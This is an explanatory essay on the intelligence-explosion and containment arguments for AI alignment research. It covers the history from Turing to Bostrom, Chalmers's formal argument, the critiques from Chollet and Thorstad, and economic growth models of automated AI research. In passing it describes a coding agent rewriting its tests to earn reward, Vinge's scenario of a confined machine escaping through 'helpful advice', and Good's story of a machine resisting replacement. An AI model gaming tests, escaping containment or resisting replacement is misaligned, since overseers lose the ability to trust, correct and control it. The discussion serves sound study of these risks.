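# Intelligence explosion and containment as reasons for AI alignment research

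## What the two arguments claim and where they came from

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. People have used two long-run arguments to justify research on it, both about superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. The first concerns an intelligence explosion, a sharp acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems doing the work of improving AI. Its proponents expect machine ability to rise faster than anyone can respond. The second concerns containment, which means limiting what an AI system can affect or communicate with, whatever its goals. Its proponents expect that a system much more able than its keepers would escape any isolation they devised. Together, the arguments suggest that superintelligence could arrive quickly and that its makers might be unable to undo a mistake.

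### Models, agents and alignment

Nearly all AI models today are neural networks, which are layers of simple connected units, with a number, called a weight, for the strength of each connection. Engineers train such a model rather than writing the rules it follows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes two stages of training. Developers first show the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images and other material, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. They then refine the model, often through reinforcement learning, in which it receives positive feedback for outputs the developers want and negative feedback for the rest. The feedback can come from people's judgements or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer.

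A model needs other software to be useful. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and filters. An AI agent is a system set up to pursue a goal with little supervision. Its developers give it tools such as a browser, a memory and control of a computer, and it plans, acts, checks the results and continues.

The alignment problem comes from how AI systems are trained. Developers choose the examples and feedback, training sets the model's weights, and nobody can yet reliably determine a model's goals from its weights. Suppose a company wants working software and rewards a coding agent whenever its program passes a set of tests. An agent that learns to rewrite the tests gets the same reward, and it may need more skill to do so than an honest agent needs. Alignment researchers look for training methods that avoid this kind of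 result, tests that reveal it, and ways to supervise work that people cannot fully check. Containment, by contrast, limits the damage by running the agent on a locked-down computer where it cannot alter the tests, but it does not change the agent's goals.

As of December 2026, the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. Methods for aligning and monitoring these systems are still imperfect.

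### How the two worries grew up together

Alan Turing had both ideas by 1951. *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) quotes two talks he wrote for BBC radio. In one, broadcast in May 1951, Turing supposed that people might keep intelligent machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", but said that humans would still feel humbled as a species. In the other, he thought that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die and could sharpen their wits on one another, and people should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

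Gonçalves reads this as satire, though it could easily be taken for the first warning about AI risk. On this reading, Turing was teasing intellectuals who feared for their jobs and standing, and he hoped learning machines would spread power more widely. The talks do contain jokes (the May one compares the danger to that of pigs or rats overtaking us), so Turing probably deserves credit more for the ideas than for warning of the danger.

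Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, raised the alarm. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), he based much of his case on the checkers programs of the time. These programs reviewed records of past games and adjusted the weight they gave to factors such as piece value and mobility. After ten to twenty hours, they could beat the person who had programmed them. To Wiener, this refuted the idea that nothing comes out of a machine except what people put in.

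Wiener also raised a problem of timing. He accepted that people may eventually understand any machine, but a fast machine can finish its task first, and then their criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". An off switch does not help someone who lacks the information to know when to use it. Wiener's example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. When a machine is too fast to interrupt, people need to be certain beforehand that they have built in the goal they actually want, and not "merely a colorful imitation of it". This is roughly the alignment problem as researchers state it now, and it can arise with a machine that is faster than its makers but no cleverer.

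Wiener wrote about machines that learn. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good added the idea that machines could build better machines, and named this the "intelligence explosion."

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made both the argument about an intelligence explosion and the argument that containment would fail in a single essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He argued that once greater-than-human intelligence drove progress, it would also drive the creation of still more intelligent successors, on ever shorter time scales. He wrote that he would be surprised if this began before 2005 or after 2030. He also argued that laws against it would fail, because the economic and military advantage was so large that a ban would only ensure that somebody else got there first.

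Eric Drexler, best known for work on nanotechnology, had proposed keeping such machines behind physical barriers or built-in rules and using only their results. Vinge thought neither would work. He argued that a confined machine thinking a million times faster than its keepers would have years of its own time to devise "helpful advice" that would also let it escape. Rules strict enough to be safe would leave the machine clearly weaker than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the dangerous kind.

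Vinge thought people were still free to set the initial conditions, much as a small nudge can decide where an avalanche starts. The essay's practical proposals were for what Vinge called intelligence amplification, rather than for alignment research. This meant building better interfaces, networks, and teams of people and computers, which might reach superhuman ability while including people.

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to create a self-improving AI. Within a few years he had concluded that such a machine would be dangerous by default, and the institute turned to how to give it goals that people could accept. It was the first organisation devoted to this problem, and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. For a decade or so, the subject drew only a small group, mostly online, with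 few academics.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, changed that with the book *Superintelligence* in 2014. Its originality lay mainly in applying the methods of analytic philosophy to what The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* called "a messy corpus of ideas that emerged at the margins of academic thought". According to an argument map titled *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, the book's thesis is that an explosion of machine intelligence is a serious possibility, and that one plausible default outcome is the extinction of human civilisation. Two of the claims supporting this thesis are about goals, and much of the debate still relies on them. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Instrumental convergence is the claim that the same intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and gaining resources,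 are useful for very different final goals.

The companies building AI took up the subject at about the same time. DeepMind's founders made an AI ethics board a condition of the company's 2014 sale to Google, according to a press interview cited in *Superintelligence 29*, the last set of notes from an online reading group on Bostrom's book. Sam Altman, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015, wrote that year that the book was the best thing he had read on AI risk. Former OpenAI staff started Anthropic in 2021 with safety as its stated purpose. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024 after 19 years. *The Misfit Prodigy* quotes its closing statement, which described "increasing administrative headwinds" from Oxford's philosophy faculty. By then most of the money and many of the researchers were at the companies.

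The move changed what "alignment" covered. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed partly as safety work, turned out to be the way to turn a raw model into a chatbot that people will pay for. Alignment in this sense is ordinary product engineering, and a laboratory can do a great deal of it without working on the problem that worried Yudkowsky.

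The older worries have nonetheless reached official documents. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, one plausible course to 2030 is a dramatic acceleration in AI progress, which could happen if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. The report also has a section on loss of control, meaning scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Based on evidence published before December 2025, it concludes that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities needed for such scenarios but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously.

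### The combined argument

Different writers stress different parts, and few of them set out the whole. Put together, the two arguments come to this:

1. People will build machines able to do AI research.
2. The work of those machines will feed back into AI development and sharply speed up progress.
3. The resulting systems will far exceed human ability, and by default they will not have the goals their makers intended.
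4. Nobody could reliably contain or correct such systems afterwards.
5. Work done beforehand can change the outcome.

The conclusion is that alignment research deserves priority now.

Premises (1) and (2), with the first half of (3), make up the intelligence explosion argument. The first two are easy to confuse. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build better successors, which then help build even better ones. This can continue at a steady or even slowing pace. Premise (2) adds that the process speeds up sharply.

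Premise (4) is a slightly broader version of the containment argument. Strictly speaking, containment means keeping a system confined, but Wiener's point about the off switch also covers correction, since the makers must notice that something is wrong and still be able to change it.

Both arguments depend on the second half of (3), about goals, but neither includes it. If superintelligent systems reliably had the goals their makers intended, a sudden explosion would still disrupt a great deal, but containing the systems would hardly be a concern. Bostrom's two claims about goals are meant to support this missing premise.

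The argument can still work without some of its premises. Without (2), AI systems might still pass human ability over several decades, and (3) and (4) would still hold, so the argument would mainly lose its support for the word "now" in the conclusion. Losing (4) would weaken the argument more, because people could then build first and fix problems afterward, as engineers have done with most technologies. Without (5), the danger would be just as great, but the sensible responses would be measures such as a ban or delay rather than research.

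### What it takes to motivate research

Someone could accept premises (1) to (4) and still see no reason to fund research. To motivate research, a problem must meet three conditions: solving it would make a large difference, more effort would bring more answers, and work is needed before the problem arrives, either because later answers would come too late or because the work takes a long time.

*Superintelligence 29* summarises the last chapter of Bostrom's book, which contains similar tests. Bostrom treats a discovery as a way of making information arrive earlier than it otherwise would. He thinks an earlier answer is worth a lot for questions about AI safety, but little for many questions in mathematics and philosophy, which later people or machines will probably be better placed to answer. He also wants work that is "elastic", meaning that it yields a lot for the effort put in, and that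 looks good in many scenarios and on many moral views. These criteria lead him to rank strategic analysis and building up a capable group of supporters ahead of technical safety research.

In practice, a problem can pass one of the tests and fail the others. In the best-known dismissal of the whole subject, Andrew Ng granted something like the first test and denied the other two. Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, said in an interview that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He did not deny that overpopulation on Mars could one day be a serious problem, with people dying of pollution, but he objected that it might be hundreds of years away and that he did not know how to work on it productively.

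Premises (1) to (4) concern whether the problem matters, and premise (5) concerns whether research can make progress on it. The need to start early depends on both (2) and (4), because a fast rise leaves little time for research once it has begun, and answers found afterwards are of no use if nobody can correct the system. Nearer problems, such as how people and machines can cooperate, have to pass the same tests but may pass them for quite different reasons.

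One participant in the reading group found Ng's position somewhat reasonable for technical work, since human-level AI seemed to need ideas that nobody yet had, but objected to his comparison with overpopulation on Mars. Overcrowding would be obvious, but there might be no clear sign when technical work on AI safety becomes possible, the participant wrote, and that moment might come too late for the work to help.

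## What an intelligence explosion is, and Good's argument for one

Good's argument takes up a few lines of a long paper that is mostly about how a brain might store meanings and recall them. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The argument then has four steps:

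1. An ultraintelligent machine would be far better than any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Steps (1) to (3) are close to true by definition. The argument depends mainly on step (4), for which Good offered little support beyond the word "unquestionably". Even if a machine can design a better one, the improvement might be slight, the work might take decades, and the next improvement might be smaller.

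Good's argument also leaves a gap at the start, because a machine that far surpasses everybody at everything is already a superintelligence. Taken literally, his explosion begins after the point that most people worry about. Good did comment on the step from human-level to ultraintelligent machines. B. V. Bowden said on British television in 1962 that a machine only as intelligent as a person would be pointless, because people can already produce human brains more easily by having children. Good answered that anyone who could build such a machine could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money.

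Good also considered a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He thought the machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment, until it had changed beyond recognition.

### The missing half of the sentence

In the paper's most famous phrase, the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make". The same sentence adds the condition that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The writer James Barrat pointed out in Gizmodo that people who quote the passage nearly always drop this condition, along with the paper's opening sentence, which says that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Omitting the condition makes Good sound like a pure enthusiast, and readers who don't see the opening sentence can easily take the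 paper for a warning.

Good expected people to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, so their control would depend on its willingness to help. If its goals were wrong, it would have a reason to give bad advice. Good had been more direct six years earlier in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), where he wrote that the explosion might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". This is close to what alignment researchers now try to do.

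Good was unsure whether an ultraintelligent machine would benefit the world. Someone had estimated the economist J. M. Keynes's value to the world at £100,000 million or more, and Good suggested that the machine might be worth a million times as much, "although the sign is uncertain". Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. No one did, but Good was more accurate about the method, predicting a very large artificial neural network that would learn partly through positive and negative reinforcement.

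### Chalmers's version

David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for work on consciousness, rebuilt the argument in *The Singularity* (2010) so that it starts from a less able machine and its assumptions are easier to see. In this version, "AI" means a machine at least as intelligent as an average person. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument is:

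1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++.

Chalmers took "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, though he added that "within years" would not be unreasonable for the later steps. He put the odds of human-level AI by 2100 at slightly better than even, and said that its arrival within three decades would be a surprise. Progress since 2010 makes those estimates look cautious. The long timeframes make the argument easier to accept but also weaken it, since a superintelligence that arrived thirty years after AI+ would hardly be the product of an explosion.

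For premise (1), Chalmers argued that the brain is a machine, which people should eventually be able to emulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight. Premise (2) depends on people creating AI by an "extendible" method, one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Machine learning is probably extendible, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer.

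Premise (3) describes the explosion. Chalmers supported it with a "proportionality thesis", which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If the thesis is true and people can build a system 10% more intelligent than themselves, that system can build one 10% more intelligent again, and so on. After n rounds, intelligence is 1.1ⁿ times the human level, and it first exceeds 100 times that level in round 49. If each gain is instead half the last (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), the rounds can continue forever, but the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

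The argument therefore depends heavily on the thesis. But Chalmers noted that the thesis has to hold only for one kind of system that people can build, and only for enough rounds to reach superintelligence.

All the premises carry the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems. Some defeaters are circumstances, such as a war or an energy shortage. Others are motivational, as when people ban the work or an AI+ decides that a successor would be against its interests. Diminishing returns do not count as a defeater, because they would mean that the ability was never there. Chalmers thought that motivation was the most likely thing to prevent an explosion. Because a ban counts as a defeater, the argument is compatible with a future in which people see an explosion coming and choose to prevent it.

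### What counts as an explosion

In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers defined an intelligence explosion as a rapid increase to superintelligence, as each generation of intelligent systems creates a more intelligent one. A broader definition requires only that AI's work on AI sharply speeds up progress, whether or not it reaches superintelligence. People often use the term for several other things too.

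Recursive self-improvement is the mechanism behind an intelligence explosion, but it can happen without causing one. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, uses "recursive self-improvement" broadly enough to include cases where people still do almost all the work, where AI only multiplies the speed of progress, or where the gains quickly fizzle out. By this definition, recursive self-improvement is already under way, because AI helps write the code for new AI systems.

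Steady, fast progress can reach superintelligence without an explosion. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, compares two steady growth rates in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). If intelligence doubled every two years, it would grow a thousandfold in twenty years. This would transform the world, but the percentage growth rate would stay constant. At 2% a year, which is also exponential growth, the same rise would take almost 350 years.

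A mathematical singularity is a point at which a quantity becomes infinite. Suppose that computing speed doubles after every two years of work by its designers, and that the designers are programs running on the computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and speed becomes infinite by the end of the fourth year. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion, because a machine could think faster without thinking better. Physics rules out infinite speed. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects it, and shows that growth can be faster than any exponential without reaching a singularity.

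An efficiency explosion is the hardest of these to distinguish from an intelligence explosion. In several recent models of AI research, AI does the work about as well as a person, and it improves by needing less computation to run. The same chips can then run more copies, which find further efficiency gains. Ord points out that this is an explosion of labour, because the number of researchers grows rapidly while each stays as clever as before. Some of the copies would presumably work on making cleverer systems, so Ord treats these models as something of a lower bound, but the models do not show that cleverer systems would result.

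Suppose AI takes over AI research and progress runs ten times faster for six months, until the good ideas run out and the old pace returns. That would fit five years of progress into half a year, which is an intelligence explosion on the broad definition, but on Chalmers's definition only if it ends in superintelligence. The broad definition seems better for asking whether people would have time to react, but under it, evidence for an explosion is not automatically evidence for superintelligence.

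AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from DeepMind, improved very quickly without an intelligence explosion. It learned the game by playing against itself, and in three days it was far better than any human player. But people had designed the program, and it did not design a better one.

A system might be superhuman in mathematics alone. Chalmers's paper covers this case with a version of the argument that does not rely on the notion of "intelligence". It requires an ability, perhaps programming, such that systems with more of it can build systems with still more. It also requires a link between that ability and the ones people care about, such as doing science or waging war. Mathematical skill sets off an explosion only if it helps enough with building AI, and the explosion spreads beyond mathematics only if other abilities rise along with it. The 2026 paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*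 warns against inferring the link from test results, since excellence at one kind of task does not justify assuming broad ability. It adds that failures at seemingly obvious tasks do not on their own rule out outstanding general intelligence. A system could presumably make silly mistakes about everyday life and still be good enough at AI research to start an explosion.

### Can intelligence grow on its own?

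François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, argued against the idea in a 2017 essay called *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. His main objection is that intelligence comes from a brain with a particular body, in a particular environment and culture, rather than from the brain alone. He argues that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and that a clever person who grew up alone in the jungle would be "but a hairless ape". Improving only the brain would then be like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting the whole factory to produce more.

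Yudkowsky replied point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). In most of his replies, he asks why the same argument would not also show that humans cannot be much smarter than chimpanzees. Chimpanzees also depend on their bodies and surroundings, yet a different brain made an enormous difference. Chollet had observed that people with extremely high IQs do not take over the world. Yudkowsky answered that all human brains have nearly the same design, so differences between people are weak evidence about what other designs could do, just as the failure of the cleverest chimpanzees to build rockets is weak evidence about what humans could do.

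Chollet argued that general intelligence does not exist, citing the "no free lunch" theorem that no problem-solving method beats random chance when results are averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied with an example about coin flips. Among all possible sequences that begin with a thousand heads, half continue with tails, so nobody can do better than guess. But in the actual world, a thousand heads in a row means that the coin is biased. Laplace's rule uses this by estimating the chance of another head as (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. It can learn the bias of any coin within a few hundred flips, whereas a rule that always predicts a 73% chance of heads works only for coins with that bias. A person is more general still, and can also notice when heads and tails alternate.

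This seems to answer the theorem completely, but it doesn't answer Chollet's point about experience. Even a very general learner has to collect data, and that takes time. Yudkowsky accepted this but objected that needing some experience does not mean needing a lot. His example was AlphaGo Zero, which took three days to surpass everything people had learned about Go, without studying a single human game. But Go is a favourable example. Unlike in much of science, a computer can collect data as fast as its chips allow, by playing against itself, and the result is always clear.

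Chollet also argued that no individual human or AI can build an AI more intelligent than itself, and that only a civilisation can, with its books, tools and millions of people. Yudkowsky replied that groups of people combine their intelligence badly. For example, in 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against thousands of people who coordinated online and had strong players advising them.

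Eryk Salvaggio (2026) raises a related difficulty in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, an article in the magazine Tech Policy Press, by asking what the "self" in self-improvement is. A model cannot improve without some signal that separates better results from worse ones. In programming and mathematics, an automatic check can supply that signal, which helps explain why models have improved so much there. Salvaggio compares a fully closed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker, so that the sound breaks up into noise.

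Salvaggio's main evidence is an experiment from the summer of 2026. Researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and had human researchers grade the agents' work. The agents managed the engineering, but they were bad at choosing hypotheses and continued with approaches that had obviously failed. The result applies to the models available then, and later ones may well do better.

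The "self" in self-improvement could be a whole laboratory, including its staff, so Good's argument does not require AI to improve itself without human help. But if people still have to choose the questions and judge the answers, the laboratory can only work as fast as they do. An explosion would probably have to wait until they handed that work over to machines too.

### Would the gains keep coming?

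Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, but objects to a demanding version of the hypothesis, in which growth in intelligence keeps accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad considers this an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence.

One reason to doubt an intelligence explosion is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. The productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first, so the remaining fish are harder to catch even for a cleverer angler. Chollet similarly argued that physics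 did not advance more between 1950 and 2000 than between 1900 and 1950. Yudkowsky broadly agreed about recent science, but blamed human bureaucracies.

The chip example also suggests a reply. Chips kept improving rapidly throughout those years because companies did enough extra research to make up for the harder problems. In an intelligence explosion, the AI systems themselves would do the extra research. Falling productivity alone does not determine whether an explosion would happen, because that also depends on whether the supply of research grows faster than the difficulty. Researchers use growth models to try to answer this question.

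Bottlenecks are another reason for doubt. If nine-tenths of a process speeds up without limit and the last tenth does not speed up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Building chip factories and power plants takes time, and Thorstad argues that one such step is enough to slow everything down. Yudkowsky accepted that bottlenecks would reduce the gains, and guessed that researchers thinking a thousand times faster might speed up AI development only fiftyfold. He also pointed to the world economy, which has kept growing exponentially because people find ways around shortages. That is a fair reply to Chollet, who had denied that complex systems can grow exponentially, but it is weaker against Thorstad, who doubts that growth would keep accelerating. A tenfold limit would still allow an explosion in the broad sense.

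Physical limits will certainly end an intelligence explosion eventually. The transistors in the best chips are already only about ten times as wide as an atom. Yudkowsky called it a fallacy to infer from such limits that there is nothing to worry about, since a supernova is dangerous even though its heat is finite. Chalmers thought it would be surprising if evolution had stopped close to the upper limit of intelligence. Ord points out that an explosion could stop well below the limits of physics if it ran into the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data.

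Thorstad also finds the positive case weak. Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis partly with the example of Alan Turing. He argues that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was fairly small, but that it enabled Turing to design a computer when the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this example samples a single moment, at the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. He adds that it confuses intelligence with design skill, since some of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent but could not have designed a computer.

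Bostrom's case in *Superintelligence* relies partly on a longer record of computer progress. Bostrom supposes that capacity had been doubling every 18 months with roughly constant effort, which would mean that improvement gets easier as systems get better. Thorstad points out that the effort was not constant, as the chip figures show. This seems right, and it removes one of the few historical trends offered as evidence for the explosive version. Thorstad's objections are much weaker against a milder forecast, in which AI research speeds up several times over for a few years and then slows.

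### What is supposed to be growing?

Thorstad's remaining argument is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips increased by a factor of about 33 million between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and other fields, exponential increases in computing power have produced roughly linear gains in performance.

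Whether growth counts as linear depends on the scale. Chess and Go players have Elo ratings, and Ord points out that an Elo rating is a logarithm of an underlying measure of strength. The ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one will beat the other, and every 400 points multiplies those odds by ten. A program that gains 400 points every few years can correctly be described as improving linearly in Elo or exponentially in strength. To compare growth rates in intelligence, people would first need to agree on what intelligence is, and they do not. Chollet, for instance, has proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills instead of how many it has. Even if everyone agreed on which of two systems was more intelligent, they would still have to decide how much more intelligent it was.

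This weakens Thorstad's evidence from games. It also affects the proportionality thesis, because gains that are proportionate on one scale may shrink on another. Chalmers saw this and answered that the argument needs a measure close to people's intuitive idea of intelligence. Ord finds that changing to a logarithmic scale preserves the distinction between growth that becomes infinite at some date and growth that doesn't, because when a quantity becomes infinite, so does its logarithm. The change does not preserve the difference between exponential and faster-than-exponential growth.

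Thorstad invited defenders of the hypothesis to produce a plausible measure that shows consistent exponential growth. One candidate now is the "time horizon" estimated by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It is the length of the tasks these systems can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The time horizon has grown exponentially in recent years, or perhaps faster. Ord warns against reading too much into it, because it behaves rather like the average time between a machine's failures. It could become infinite because a system had stopped making mistakes on that kind of task, even if the system still learned slowly or lacked creativity.

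Measuring time instead of intelligence partly avoids the problem. If AI systems reach a level in one month that people without AI would have needed a year to reach, progress is twelve times faster, whatever scale is used for intelligence. This method requires agreement about which systems are better, but not about how much better they are. It also requires an estimate of how long people would have taken without AI, which nobody can observe once AI is doing much of the work.

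## When the feedback loop would accelerate: the growth models

In 1995, Charles Jones published a model to explain growth in whole economies. Economists have since borrowed it to compare the growing supply of research with the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In the model, ideas keep getting harder to find, so technology improves at a steady rate only because the population, and with it the number of researchers, keeps growing.

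Most recent work applies the model to a software-driven explosion, in which algorithms, data and code improve while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. A laboratory can use an improved AI system for research almost immediately, but new chips require manufacturing and construction that take years.

### The standard model

Economists usually measure the quality of AI software, A, by how little computing power it needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If this year's methods need a third of the computing power that last year's did, A has tripled. The other main quantity is research labour, E. In the version that Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, A rises at the rate

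dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which is the percentage by which software improves in a given time:

growth rate = E^λ ÷ A^β

The exponent λ (lambda) stands for crowding. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. But researchers duplicate one another's work and wait for one another's results, so economists expect λ to be lower. At 0.5, doubling the researchers speeds progress up by 41%. The exponent β (beta) stands for the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If β is 1, the growth rate halves each time A doubles, unless the laboratory adds researchers.

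The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, r. If a laboratory permanently doubles its research labour, the growth rate of A jumps, then falls as ideas get harder to find. By the time the growth rate returns to its old level, A has doubled r times. The software is then four times as good if r is 2, but only 41% better if r is 0.5.

As long as people do the research, labour grows only as fast as laboratories can hire. Full automation changes this. If software becomes twice as efficient to run, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E rises in proportion to A. Substituting A for E gives

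growth rate = constant × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, every improvement raises the growth rate and progress accelerates. If r is exactly 1, growth stays exponential. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls, although A keeps rising.

It is fairly safe to assume that labour rises in proportion to A when A measures the cost of running a system. But a lot of progress makes AI systems more capable instead of cheaper. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to these gains too, and admit that this is questionable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the two effects. In its model, better technology lets each chip do more research and also shrinks the share of research tasks that only people can do. Both matter because the tasks are complements, meaning that plenty of one cannot make up for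 a lack of another. For example, extra copies of an AI system add little if they are all waiting for a decision that only the human staff can make.

### What the model predicts with numbers in it

Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, work through an example with λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, which makes r about 1.4. The exponents differ by 0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, an estimate of how long software improvements alone now take to double the efficiency of training. Nine doublings take about 17 months. Progress is ten times faster after about 8.5 doublings, when a year's worth of today's progress would take about five weeks.

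Lowering λ to 0.70 and leaving everything else the same reduces r to about 0.7. The difference between the exponents becomes −0.31, so each doubling takes about 1.24 times as long as the last.

| Doubling of A | λ = 1.40: length (months) | λ = 1.40: total so far | λ = 0.70: length (months) | λ = 0.70: total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2nd | 3.4 | 7.9 | 5.6 | 10.1 |
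| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.6 | 6.9 | 17.0 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.1 | 10.6 | 36.2 |
| 7th | 0.9 | 16.1 | 16.3 | 65.7 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.3 | 25.1 | 111.1 |

After 17 months, software is about 500 times as efficient when λ is 1.40 and eight times as efficient when λ is 0.70. AI does all the research in both cases, so full automation alone is not enough for an explosion.

The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β. If λ and β were 0.70 and 0.505, half of what Chan and colleagues assume, r would still be about 1.4, but progress would take about 32 months to become ten times faster. A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe because it means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the speed of progress, as if they never got in one another's way. The 17-month estimate is therefore less certain than the claim that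 r is above 1, which is not very firm either.

### Where the estimates of r come from

The exponents come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), a post for the research organisation Epoch AI. Ho and Whitfill counted the papers published in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models as a stand-in for research effort in each field, and compared the growth in papers with estimates of how fast software had improved. Their central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% intervals are wide: 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, and 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71 for the other two fields. Ho and Whitfill themselves call a λ above 1 unrealistic. They hope the data can determine the ratio even though the data cannot determine the separate exponents.

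Ho and Whitfill also estimated r without counting papers. If software improves at a constant rate, r is the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research inputs. They estimate that OpenAI's computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year between 2022 and 2025, and its staff about 2.3-fold. Weighted by their shares of spending, these inputs together grew about 3.2-fold a year, while software efficiency roughly tripled, which makes r about 0.96. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make a similar calculation in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and get about 1, though the two estimates are not fully independent because Whitfill co-wrote both works. Measuring a laboratory's inputs therefore puts r almost exactly on the threshold, whereas counting papers suggests acceleration.

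Both methods miss some of the research effort. Counting only papers on language, for example, leaves out computer vision research, to which the "residual connections" in language models owe a lot. Figures from one company leave out the university research its staff learn from. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than the companies have, so including it would lower the measured growth of inputs and raise the estimate of r.

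There are also reasons to think r is lower than the estimates. Laboratories found their software improvements while computing power was growing rapidly, and some of those improvements work well only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is much better than older designs in large training runs but only slightly better in small ones. In a software-driven explosion the stock of chips hardly grows, so laboratories could not count on gains of this kind. This seems to be the most serious objection to the estimates, because it concerns the situation they are supposed to predict.

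Chan and colleagues point to two things that would raise r. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, such as better use of tools. They may also give too little weight to researchers' ability, since even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius.

Ho and Whitfill think more statistical analysis of the same data will not settle much. They would prefer experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing what they discover. Some of these would involve testing ideas at the scale of the largest models, which only a few companies can afford.

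### Could a shortage of computing power stop the loop?

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. The calculations above leave this out, and including it can reverse the result. Ho and Whitfill consider an intermediate case in which extra labour always helps, but less than extra labour and extra computing power together. The condition then depends on r multiplied by labour's share of the research, which they put at about a third. This reduces their estimates of r from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.6, too low for an explosion.

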